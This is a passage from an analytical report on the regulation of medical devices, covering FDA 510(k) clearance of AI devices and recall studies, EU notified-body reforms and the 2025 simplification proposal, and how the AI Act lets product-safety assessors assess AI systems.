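In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, reviewing the route at the FDA's request, concluded that a finding of substantial equivalence cannot ensure that a device is safe and effective, and called for ending the route. Shapiro thinks ending it would be a serious mistake. In 1976 Congress had expected the FDA to write performance standards for hundreds of types of moderate-risk device, but the agency wrote very few. Sorting the existing types into classes alone took 14 years. The agency could not have put thousands of devices a year through full approval, and Shapiro argues that trying to do so might have strangled the industry.

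The comparison lets the FDA concentrate on what has changed, much as the second laboratory does when it evaluates a smartcard on a certified chip. This makes sense for a small improvement to a familiar device. If surgeons have used a suture successfully for thirty years, that experience is probably better evidence about a nearly identical suture than a short trial of the new one would be. But the argument depends on the predicate having a good record, and the legal test does not require anyone to show that it has one.

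In 2023 the FDA tried to address this with draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*, which recommends predicates that reached the market on well-established test methods, perform at least as well as expected, and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The agency had earlier considered publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, but decided against it after public comments. An old implant may have a long record of safe use, whereas newer software may have better security. Everhart and colleagues found somewhat fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was older, which slightly supports the idea that older predicates can be safe.

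The FDA still labels the guidance a draft, and it would not be binding even if finalized. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it as "under construction", along with guidance on the evidence needed for implants.

### AI software with older relatives

Nearly all AI-based medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. An early study by Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), traced the chains of earlier devices behind those cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third had an immediate predecessor without AI. The AI's task often changed along the chains, especially in radiology, and the researchers saw these changes as a safety concern. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

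The FDA can clear a product that uses a neural network as equivalent to a program without one. Under the statute, the network can count as a different technological characteristic, and clearance is possible if both products help a radiologist measure the same thing and the data show that the new one does it as well. Much depends on how broadly one describes the intended use. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* criticises the FDA for permissive readings of this term, which have over time let significantly altered devices count as equivalent to established ones. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a study of AI for intensive care, gives three examples of devices whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image: BriefCase, Lung AI and a tool that checks the position of breathing tubes.

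This scope gap is large for AI. One network's success at finding bleeding in brain scans is little evidence that another network will find a collapsed lung on an X-ray. The manufacturer can fill the gap with test results for the new software, and submissions for AI devices often include them. The clearance is then only as reliable as those tests, and the predicate adds little assurance.

More recent chains contain more AI and have shorter links. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 used the 510(k) route, which took a median of 151 days. The other nine went through De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device without a suitable predicate and took a median of 372 days. About a third of the predicates were still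 not AI devices. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy patients that a test classifies correctly. That is low, even allowing for software that does not make diagnoses, which these measures would not suit.

The median age of the predicates in that study was 2.2 years, and a quarter were 1.2 years old or less. Among recalled AI devices, the median time from authorisation to recall is about 15 months. A company can therefore easily cite a predicate whose faults have not yet had time to appear.

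Two recent studies examine whether clinical testing makes a recall less likely. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Most recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly, but larger companies may also have more units in use and report problems more reliably.

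*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. Recall rates also differed by product type, at 12.1% for products that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. After the researchers adjusted for such features, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

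Ren and colleagues treat missing information about clinical studies as one of the most important risk factors, but their estimate for it, a hazard 1.39 times as high with a range from 0.84 to 3.52, is compatible with no effect. The two studies also used the same FDA list and overlapping sets of recalls, so their agreement partly reflects shared evidence. Clinical testing probably makes a difference, but these data don't show how much. The recall rates for AI devices are lower than the 11.4% Everhart and colleagues found for 510(k) devices in general, though many of the AI devices have been on sale for only a few years.

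AI devices also change after clearance. The FDA can approve a plan for future updates in advance, and 28 of the 168 devices from 2024 had one. The statute bars the FDA from using a version changed under such a plan as the comparison for a new device. This prevents updates that nobody reviewed individually from becoming the baseline for the next product. It also means that the FDA may compare a new device with a version of the predicate that hospitals no longer use.

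Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require testing on new patients before clearance, or issue clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. An expiry date would help with devices that go on sale with little evidence. But when a clearance lapsed, the FDA would have to decide what happens to devices already cleared with that device as their predicate. There could be several, since the gap between a device's clearance and its predicate's is about two years.

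## How the EU reformed its device assessors, 2012 to 2026

European certificates for medical devices expire after five years at most, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing that limit. The proposal would also relax several controls on notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices. The EU introduced those controls after the PIP scandal, in response to evidence that some notified bodies, which manufacturers could choose for themselves, were too easy to satisfy.

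### A hip that did not exist

In 2012, undercover reporters from the medical journal *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as a Chinese company with a new hip implant, the Changi TMH. They had modelled the imaginary implant on a metal-on-metal hip that its maker had recalled worldwide. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations, as Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) reported. Europe then had 78 notified bodies for devices.

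The reporters wrote in their file that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, but according to Medindia, the hip still passed. Unlike PIP, the imaginary company had disclosed the danger in its file.

Some of the staff the reporters met behaved more like sales agents than assessors. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reported an allegation that an executive at SGS in Budapest explained how to sell the Chinese hip through a Hungarian company, so that buyers would take it for a European product. Another notified body, EVPU, allegedly described how easily the manufacturer could set up a British representative and label the hip as American. One meeting with a European certifier took place in an office block in Seoul (Cohen, 2012, *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*).

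The reporters obtained quotations, not certificates, and a full assessment would normally have included an audit of a factory, which they did not have. They also chose the 14 bodies, so the test can't show how many of the 78 would have approved the hip. But a manufacturer needs only one certificate, and it counts in every member state, so the average notified body's strictness matters less than the strictness of the most lenient one with the right designation. In *Notified bodies*, Cohen (2012) reported two views of the European system from a debate in the US Congress, "slick and efficient" and "opaque and patchy". Both could be accurate, but for different assessors.

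A similar test became widely known in 2018 through the Implant Files, an investigation of the device industry by an international group of journalists. The Dutch reporter Jet Schouten had offered notified bodies the kind of net used to hold supermarket mandarins, describing it as a mesh for pelvic surgery. They replied encouragingly, but none issued a certificate. Like the fictitious hip, the net mainly tested how assessors treat a new customer with a paper file.

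### Repairs

The European Commission made some changes without waiting for new legislation. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states visited notified bodies together with the national authority. The larger reform was Regulation 2017/745, the Medical Devices Regulation, which replaced the old directive and took effect on 26 May 2021. While preparing it, the Commission checked its plans against the PIP case in what it called a "stress test".

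The regulation now requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years, and to test samples from the production line or the market. TÜV had visited PIP only by appointment. A non-binding Commission recommendation of 2013 had asked for more frequent surprise visits, one every three years. For Class III devices, regular surveillance must also include a test of essential materials and, "where appropriate", a check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices, which is almost exactly the comparison that would have exposed PIP in 2004.

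Joint assessment is meant to prevent lenient supervision. Under the old system, each state designated its own notified bodies, although patients in every member state were affected. A state that supervised strictly could lose business to a more lenient neighbour. Now a team of three, normally one expert from the Commission and two from other member states, examines each applicant alongside the national authority. The state still designates the body, but does so after outside experts have seen its files and staff.

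The rules require anyone who reviews a device to have a relevant degree and four years of experience in healthcare products or a related field, including two with the kind of technology under review. A lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Notified bodies may not advise clients on the design or marketing of the devices they assess, which would cover much of what the reporters say they heard in 2012. A manufacturer may not apply to several notified bodies at once for the same assessment, though it can still collect quotations from several, as the reporters did from 14. It must also disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications.

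Every assessor also had to apply again, which proved expensive. Designations under the old directives became void on 26 May 2021 and could not be carried into the new system.

A panel of outside experts also reviews the notified body's work on some high-risk devices, namely Class III implants and certain Class IIb devices that deliver or remove medicines. The notified body sends the panel its report on the manufacturer's clinical evidence, and the panel may give an opinion. The notified body can depart from that opinion but must justify doing so. A panel of orthopaedic specialists would probably have noticed the metal ions in the Changi file. A panel would have been less useful against PIP, because it reads what the manufacturer and the notified body have written and does not test the device.

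None of the reforms removes the notified body's interest in keeping its client, because the manufacturer still chooses the body and pays it. Prescrire, an independent French medical journal, criticised the Commission's plans on this point after the PIP scandal, arguing that evidence of conflicts of interest already showed notified bodies were unfit to assess high-risk devices. That claim goes further than the evidence. Neither hoax compared notified bodies with public agencies, and the FDA cleared a metal-on-metal hip in 2008 even though manufacturers don't choose their FDA reviewers.

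### Fewer assessors and more work

The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to roughly 20 when the regulation took effect in May 2021. It had risen to 51 by December 2025, with 19 for laboratory tests and other in vitro diagnostics, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Some bodies left for reasons other than poor work. British bodies left the system with Brexit, and some small bodies gave up device work because the new requirements cost too much.

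The remaining assessors had more work, because devices already on the market needed new certificates under stricter rules. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. The last of the old certificates were due to expire in May 2024. SGS, one of the notified bodies, estimates that the process can take 6 to 18 months, depending on the applicant's experience. This does not include the time a manufacturer spends finding an assessor with capacity.

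The reforms caused part of the shortage. In its evaluation of the new rules, the European Commission found that they had strengthened the designation and oversight of notified bodies, but that designation was fragmented and slow, which reduced capacity. It also found that notified bodies still applied the requirements differently. Joint assessment was meant to remove these differences, but after several years it had only partly done so.

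This has some bearing on the AI Act, which needs its own assessors. Team-NB, the device assessors' trade association, warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the Act's application (Taylor 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

### A transfer through time

The EU dealt with the shortage by extending the old certificates. Regulation 2023/607, adopted in March 2023, lets manufacturers keep selling many devices based on an assessment under the old directives until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class. Here the assessment result carries over from an older, weaker law to its replacement, rather than between two laws in force at the same time, as in the earlier cases.

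Suppose a notified body certified a Class III suture in June 2018 for the usual five years. The certificate would originally have expired in June 2023. Under the extension, the maker can rely on it until 31 December 2027, nine and a half years after the assessment.

The extension applies only if the suture still complies with the old directive, its design and purpose have not changed significantly, and it does not present an unacceptable risk to health. The maker also had to adopt a quality system that meets the new regulation and apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024, then sign an agreement with a notified body by 26 September 2024. The new rules on incident reporting and market surveillance apply to the suture as well, and a notified body continues to supervise it.

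These conditions do limit the extension. The ban on significant changes helps prevent outdated evidence, because the certificate should still describe the product. But it also has a perverse effect, since a maker that substantially improves its device loses the extension. The application to a notified body shows only that the maker has sought assessment, not whether the device would pass.

The scope gap consists of whatever the new regulation requires and the old directive did not, above all stronger clinical evidence. The gap may be harmless for a suture that surgeons have used for decades, but it could be large for a complicated implant, and weak clinical evidence was one of the main reasons for the reform. The old certificate postpones the question of whether a device meets the new requirements, without creating a presumption that it does. Until the period ends, evidence that an implant's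 clinical data fall short of the new standard therefore has little legal effect and does not by itself show that the maker is breaking the law. An inspector needs to show an unacceptable risk or the failure of another condition.

Software can benefit even more. Under the old directive, the makers of many diagnostic programs could put them in Class I and do the assessment themselves. The new regulation puts most such programs in higher classes that require a notified body. But a maker that signed its declaration before 26 May 2021 and has met the other conditions can keep selling its program until the end of 2028. Because this extension relies on the maker's own declaration and requires no earlier certificate, a hospital could be using the software in 2028 although no outside assessor has ever approved it.

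Letting the certificates expire on schedule would probably have been worse in the short run. Hospitals would have lost thousands of devices, most of which had caused no trouble, because assessors had no time to read the files. The directive's assessments also had some value, and several years of use had added evidence about the devices. But the extension protected the certificates of lenient and strict notified bodies equally. The European Commission now describes the repeated extensions as a short-term solution that could not fix the underlying problems. The extensions also gave little reward to manufacturers that had prepared for the original deadline.

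### The December 2025 proposal

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the device regulations. The proposal would keep notified bodies at the centre of the system but have them check less, and less often. The table compares the main rules.

| Subject | Regulation 2017/745 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Valid for five years at most | No general limit; periodic reviews in proportion to risk |
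| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only "for-cause" |
| Ordinary surveillance audits | At least once a year | Every two years if the absence of safety issues justifies it; remote audits possible |
| Technical files of medium-risk devices | Sampling continues during surveillance | One representative device at the start; later checks only if data raise concerns |
| Outside clinical scrutiny | Class III implants and some Class IIb devices | Class III implants, with power to add others |
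| Oversight of notified bodies | Full reassessment every five years | Joint teams take part in monitoring at least every two years |

The Commission estimates that the measures would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment, saying it had little time and no real alternatives to compare. It published a separate analysis of the evidence and the savings.

There is a reasonable case for dropping the five-year limit. A renewal takes an assessor's time even if the device has not changed and nobody has reported a problem. Repeated renewals can also miss an old flaw, as they did with Infineon's chips. Periodic reviews could be more useful if notified bodies spent the time saved on devices with worrying data. A notified body could still limit a certificate's validity with good reason, such as when a manufacturer has to collect more clinical data after approval.

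But an expiry date also determines what happens if nobody acts. At present the certificate ends unless the notified body renews it, so a manufacturer that can't supply the evidence eventually loses its status. Without an expiry date, the certificate would continue until the notified body suspended or withdrew it, which it would have to justify to a paying client and perhaps to a court. Any legal status that depended on the certificate under another law would no longer end automatically either. The EU would be moving away from the kind of expiry date that Lee and colleagues suggested for AI devices in the United States.

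The change to unannounced audits is harder to defend. Allowing such visits only "for-cause" comes close to the old directive as the Court of Justice read it in *Schmitt*, and the PIP litigation showed that a notified body and its critics can disagree sharply about what counts as a sign of trouble. Random visits avoid that dispute, and they may deter fraud even in factories not visited that year.

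The proposal would also extend the use of old evidence. Makers of "orphan" devices, which serve small groups of patients, could keep selling products certified under the old directives beyond 2028, subject to conditions and once an expert panel had confirmed the devices' orphan status. Some of these devices have no alternative, and patients could lose them without the rule. But reliance on the old certification would then have no fixed end date.

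The proposal would also make it easier for a manufacturer to rely on clinical data from an equivalent device. At present the manufacturer may need a contract with the other device's maker for access to its technical file, and few companies want to sign one with a competitor. The European Commission would remove the contract requirement and adapt the criteria for equivalence. This would move Europe a little closer to the American 510(k) route, although the European manufacturer would rely on the other device's data, which someone has to assess, rather than on its legal status. Without access to the file, the assessor would find it harder to tell whether two similar-looking implants are equivalent.

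The proposal would make some controls stricter. It would bring experts from other states into the regular monitoring of notified bodies, which now face a full joint reassessment only every five years. The Commission could set the level and structure of notified bodies' fees and would require lower fees for small manufacturers. A separate draft regulation of 12 December 2025 lays down procedures for notified bodies' assessments, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026).

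### Medical AI under the proposal

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products under Section A laws, alongside those laws. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under Section B laws, and the rest depends on what the EU writes into those laws. The December proposal would move the device regulations from Section A to Section B.

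The stated reason is to prevent overlapping requirements. The Commission could adopt specific AI requirements for devices but would not have to. If it did, it would have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. A direct duty on the maker of a diagnostic algorithm would thus be replaced by requirements that the Commission might adopt later, in a different form. Until then, the algorithm would have to meet the device regulation's safety and performance requirements, which are demanding in some respects but do not cover every subject in the AI Act.

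Notified bodies that assess AI devices would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements for assessors. The EU could therefore have assessors qualified to examine AI risks but no detailed AI requirements for them to apply. The device regulations would explicitly mention cybersecurity, which matters because the CRA exempts medical devices, and their makers can't use a CRA declaration to satisfy the AI Act.

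CPME, which represents European doctors, wants to keep the current arrangement. It argued that the AI Act already contains simplifications for medical devices and that further guidance would help manufacturers more than another change of framework (CPME, 2026). The notified bodies also want the Act to keep applying to devices.

### Reactions and status

The European Parliament had called for reform in October 2024, and a month later nine member states, including Germany, France and Ireland, set out the changes they wanted in a joint paper. The Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) summarised the complaints as unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays before patients get new devices.

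The Commission received 427 valid submissions when it asked for evidence in autumn 2025. Companies and business associations sent 260, non-governmental organisations sent 36, notified bodies sent five and a consumer organisation sent one. The non-governmental organisations may have included patient groups. The responses broadly supported simplification, but they are a poor guide to how patients would weigh faster access against fewer checks.

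MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' association, argues that less routine paperwork would let assessors concentrate on devices that raise concerns. It supports remote audits and "targeted" unannounced ones. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV companies, publicised an open letter from notified bodies that took the opposite view. Its managing director, Joachim Bühler, warned that defects would often come to light only after a suspicion arose or someone was harmed. The association has a financial interest in more audits, since it also complained that the reform endangered the notified bodies' economic basis, but PIP is a good example of what Bühler describes.

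Both sides rely on data from devices in use, and notified bodies may not have enough of it. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group asked the European authorities to give notified bodies access to Eudamed, the EU's device database, so that these bodies could carry out the risk-based oversight in the proposal. TÜV had made a similar complaint in the PIP case. If notified bodies may make unannounced visits only for cause, they need a reliable way to learn of problems that would justify a visit. The EESC's *Proposal for a Regulation*, an opinion from the EU body that represents employers, workers and civil society, welcomes simplification but warns against further differences between notified bodies.

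The proposal was not adopted by the summer of 2026, although Simmons & Simmons had expected in March that it would be. The Parliament's public health committee later approved a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with some changes, as RAPS reported in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The member states must also agree before the proposal becomes law.

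### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

Device makers select and pay their own assessors, and neither the 2017 reform nor the new proposal changes that. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when someone else selects and pays the assessor. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, went into a reformed system, and the others continued as before.

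In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants soon after the audit, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these checks.

The ordinary system produced unreliable reports. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not. Plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

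Some auditors in the Gujarat study worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully on the plants that the researchers assigned them, but continued to report falsely on the plants that hired them directly. This is strong evidence that the problem was the auditors' incentives rather than their competence. Most of the EU's reforms since 2012 have dealt with competence and supervision, and the Gujarat result suggests that such reforms can leave much of the problem in place.

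The comparison is limited because a second person can check a pollution reading in an afternoon, whereas a notified body's verdict on an implant rests on judgements about materials, clinical data and factory procedures, on which two honest assessors may disagree. The European bodies also have more to lose than a small Indian audit firm, including their designation and, after PIP, large sums in damages. Apart from the accuracy bonus, the researchers introduced the parts of the reform together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks.

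Random assignment would also be difficult with 51 notified bodies, not all of which are designated for every kind of device. If only three can assess a certain heart valve and two of them are full, only one can be assigned. A manufacturer might also have to explain a complicated product to a new assessor at each review. A central fund would be easier to arrange, especially if the Commission gained the power to set fees, but fixing fees would not help much if manufacturers could still switch to another notified body.

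Back-checks would fit the European system best. Each year a second notified body or a public laboratory could re-examine a random sample of recently certified devices without seeing the first assessor's conclusions. The joint teams that monitor notified bodies already review how those bodies work and could use the results to see which ones miss the most problems. Back-checks would mainly require assessors' time, some of which the December proposal would free.

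## Product-safety assessors who become AI assessors

Some of Europe's product-safety assessors will also assess AI systems. In the earlier European cases, a result about a product, such as a certificate or declaration, took effect under another law. Here the assessor's own status carries over, so a body that a state approved to assess lifts or heart valves gains the power to assess neural networks. This applies to AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of them. The AI Act treats these systems as high-risk if the product law requires an outside assessor. Section A of its Annex I now lists eleven product laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices.

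Suppose a notified body holds designations for lifts and for medical devices. A software company brings it a program that finds fractures on X-rays, and a lift maker brings it a camera system that keeps the doors open while someone stands between them. Both products rely on neural networks. The body's engineers know lifts and imaging equipment well, but that doesn't show they can judge either network.

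### Becoming an AI assessor

A body that wants an AI designation applies to its state's notifying authority, the public authority that designates and monitors assessors. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, sets out the steps. The applicant describes the AI systems it claims to be competent to assess and includes an accreditation certificate if it has one. If the authority approves, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if the state relied on other documents.

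This is lighter than the procedure for device assessors, in which experts from other states have examined each applicant since the PIP reforms. The Commission can still investigate an AI assessor whose competence is in doubt, and can itself withdraw the designation if the state does nothing.

Accreditation also helps an applicant show that it meets the requirements for notified bodies in Article 31. Under Article 32, a body that meets the relevant harmonised standards for assessors is presumed to comply with those requirements "in so far as" the standards cover them. European co-operation for Accreditation, an association of accreditation bodies, recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act's own assessment procedure. This is the general standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The recommendation isn't binding, but Jacobs and colleagues think it is the right choice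 because the procedure covers both the provider's organisation and the product's technical documentation.

They also found that the standards recommended for assessors under the product laws suit AI well, though nobody chose them with AI in mind. That is reassuring, although they work in accreditation themselves. Meeting a general standard can show that a body is impartial and methodical, but the standard is less likely to cover the requirement in Article 31(11) for staff with experience of "the relevant types of AI systems". Where it doesn't, the accreditation body or the notifying authority has to check that experience directly.

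The 2026 amendments shorten the designation process for existing notified bodies. Under Article 29(4), documents and certificates from an earlier designation may "support and expedite" the new one. Article 28(8) provides for a single application and a unified assessment under both the AI Act and a product law, but only where the product law also provides for them. Most of these laws predate the AI Act, so legislators will probably have to amend them first. The authority under the product law handles the single application unless the member state chooses another. According to recital 17, the aim is to avoid duplication "while maintaining the same level of scrutiny".

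Article 28(8) also lets a body designated under several product laws apply just once for an AI designation that counts for all of them. The imaginary body could therefore use one AI designation for both the fracture program and the lift doors. This is mostly sensible, because its lift designation already covers its knowledge of lifts, and examining the same AI specialists again would add little. But if the device authority handled the application, it may have looked mainly at whether the specialists understand medical images. It may never have asked about the poor light, prams and dogs on leads that a camera over a lift door has to handle.

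### What the competence codes distinguish

Annex XIV, added in 2026, is meant to keep a designation within the assessor's competence. Applicants use its 22 codes to specify the AI systems they want to assess, and authorities use them to notify the scope of each designation. Eleven codes correspond to the product laws in Section A and three to biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition. The remaining eight describe the technology, with separate codes for systems that process structured data, signals and audio, text, and images and video, as well as for symbolic AI, systems that learn from their environment, generative AI and other emerging technologies.

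The hypothetical body would need the product codes for lifts and medical devices, and the technology code for images and video. A body with experience only of tables of laboratory values should not get the image and video code, even if it has assessed medical software for years. Without the codes, a state could designate a body for "AI" in general.

The technology codes are broad, however. A single code covers a fracture detector, a lift camera and any other system that processes images. "Agentic AI", which means systems that carry out tasks with some independence, shares a code with every emerging technology that doesn't fit elsewhere. Even within radiology, two networks can be very different, as the American clearance record showed, and the codes do not separate them. The authority therefore has to decide what experience justifies each code, and the body has to put suitable people on each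 job. The Commission can add or divide codes by delegated act.

### Assessing AI before designation

Article 43(3) transfers status most directly. Under it, bodies notified under the Section A laws "shall have the power" to assess high-risk AI systems as part of the product assessment. They don't need an AI designation at first, but an authority must already have checked them against four of the twelve paragraphs of Article 31 during notification under the product law. The table lists all twelve.

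| Paragraph of Article 31 | Requirement | Must the authority have checked it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal personality under national law | No |
| 2 | Suitable organisation, quality management, resources and cybersecurity | No |
| 3 | A structure that ensures confidence in the results | No |
| 4 | Independence from the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest | Yes |
| 5 | No direct part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI; no conflicting consultancy | Yes |
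| 6 | Documented procedures to keep the organisation impartial | No |
| 7 | Confidentiality | No |
| 8 | Procedures that take account of the provider's size and the system's complexity | No |
| 9 | Liability insurance | No |
| 10 | Integrity and competence in the specific field, including in work done on the body's behalf | Yes |
| 11 | Enough permanent staff with knowledge of the relevant AI, data and legal requirements | Yes |
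| 12 | Coordination with other bodies and knowledge of current standards | No |

The selection is reasonable because it covers independence and competence, the qualities an assessor most needs. The product laws have their own versions of many of the other requirements, so a lift assessor will normally already have legal personality and insurance.

Cybersecurity is a more worrying omission. An AI assessor may need full access to the provider's training and testing data. Team-NB, the device assessors' association, warned in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that protecting such data while an assessor receives it or views it remotely might be too demanding in practice. The company behind the fracture program might have to share thousands of patients' X-rays. Data protection law would apply to the X-rays, but under Article 43(3) the assessor could receive them before any authority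 had checked its defences against the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

The competence condition in paragraph 11 requires knowledge of the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk systems, which did not exist before 2024. A device authority that approved a body in 2020 could not have checked its staff's knowledge of those requirements, however closely it examined the software engineers. On a strict reading, a notification from that time is not enough unless the authority has since examined the staff again, while on a lenient reading, general competence in software would be enough. The words "evidenced through the assessment as part of the existing notification" fit the strict reading better, but they may also lead authorities to look for the evidence in old files.

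The competence codes probably don't bind a body at this stage, because they define the scope of an AI designation, which a body acting under Article 43(3) does not yet have. Device assessors have separate codes for software under their own law, but those don't distinguish the AI technologies in Annex XIV. A sentence in the annex also seems to rule out the whole arrangement, because it allows only bodies designated in accordance with the AI Act to carry out conformity assessments. Recital 43 contains the same rule, but only the annex is binding.

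A court would probably treat Article 43(3) as a specific exception to this general rule, because the power it grants would otherwise have no effect. On that reading, the codes, which are the main safeguard against assessors working outside their competence, would not apply to the assessors who have had the least scrutiny. For now, only the four paragraphs and the product-law authority's judgement limit what these assessors can assess.

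The dates create another difficulty. Bodies that use this power must apply for AI designation by 28 January 2028, but the requirements for AI in products apply only from 2 August 2028. According to recital 18, the bodies should have the power for 18 months from 27 July 2026. If that limit is strict, the power will end before any product has to meet the requirements. Only manufacturers that want an early assessment would benefit, and a body with an unfinished assessment in January 2028 would have to stop unless it had obtained its designation.

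Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying for designation but no date on which a body's power to assess ends. The more practical reading is that a body that applies on time can continue until the authority decides, while one that misses the deadline has to wait for designation. But the article doesn't settle this or specify what happens to completed assessments if the authority refuses the application.

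The rules for designated bodies are much clearer about what happens to their certificates. If an authority withdraws a designation, the body must tell its clients within ten days. The authority must review the certificates, report within three months, and require the body to suspend or withdraw any that should not have been issued. The others remain valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The national authority can extend this in three-month steps, up to a total of 12 months. These rules address withdrawal failure better than the CRA's articles on certificates do. But they apply when a body loses its AI designation, so they do not clearly cover a body that never had one.

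### Procedures made for other products

For products under Section A, the AI Act also uses the assessment procedures in existing product laws. Jacobs and colleagues mapped which procedures each law offers and found that each of the eight basic procedures in Decision 768/2008 was available for at least one category of product. Some of these procedures involve no outside assessor, so they don't lead to high-risk status on their own.

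Few of the borrowed procedures resemble the one that legislators designed for AI in Annex VII of the Act. In the Annex VII procedure, a notified body audits the provider's quality management system, examines the AI system's technical documentation and returns for surveillance. This procedure closely follows one variant of procedure H, which among the Section A laws is available only for lifts and cableways. Several of the other borrowed procedures, including B, C, F and G, do not require an audit of the quality system. Under the Act as first adopted, a notified body could therefore approve a product containing AI without asking how the manufacturer monitors the AI after sale.

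Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-time examination of an AI system is inconclusive, because the system may keep learning, get worse over time or behave in ways that nobody can predict from its design. The evidence therefore includes how the manufacturer deals with such changes. This argument is strong when a system learns in use, but it applies less to a lift camera whose network never changes, although the camera's surroundings may.

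The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have added the missing audit, but it would also have deleted the sentence that applied Annex VII's rules on examining the AI system to the borrowed procedures. Jacobs and colleagues warned that these changes would "invert this vulnerability". Where a product law relied on quality assurance alone, an assessor could have approved the manufacturer's organisation without examining the AI system. A similar gap between auditing the manufacturer and examining the product allowed PIP to keep its certificate while it filled implants with the wrong gel.

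The study appeared on 17 July 2026, a week before the Official Journal published the final law, in which the legislators had already avoided the problem. The adopted Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system and also applies the Annex VII points on technical documentation, access to data, testing and surveillance. The notified body therefore has to examine both the company's procedures and the evidence about the fracture program itself.

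The assessor may still never run the program. Team-NB's position paper describes additional tests by the assessor as an option when the documentation doesn't clearly show compliance. If the company's own test results look convincing, the assessor can rely on them, even though the company chose the X-rays for those tests. The adopted text therefore guarantees that an outsider examines the AI system's documentation, which is more than the proposal would have guaranteed but less than an independent test.

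Some product laws, such as the one for toys, let manufacturers avoid outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues noticed that, read literally, the AI Act would not count AI in such products as high-risk, because outside assessment is not strictly compulsory. They argued against this reading because Article 43(3) contains a rule for exactly these products. The amended article supports their view by confirming that a high-risk AI system does not by itself force the manufacturer to use a notified body. But a manufacturer that wants to do without one must also apply harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. As long as the AI standards are unfinished and there are no common specifications, manufacturers can't use this option.

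### Custom-made devices

Another gap in the mapping still lets most custom-made medical devices with AI avoid both outside assessment and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A custom-made device is made for a particular patient on a written prescription, and it needs outside assessment by a notified body only if it is a Class III implant. The AI Act counts AI in a device as high-risk only if the device needs such an assessment. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient. This software is in Class III but isn't an implant, so the Act does not treat it as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that the legislators never intended this result, and they call for urgent correction.

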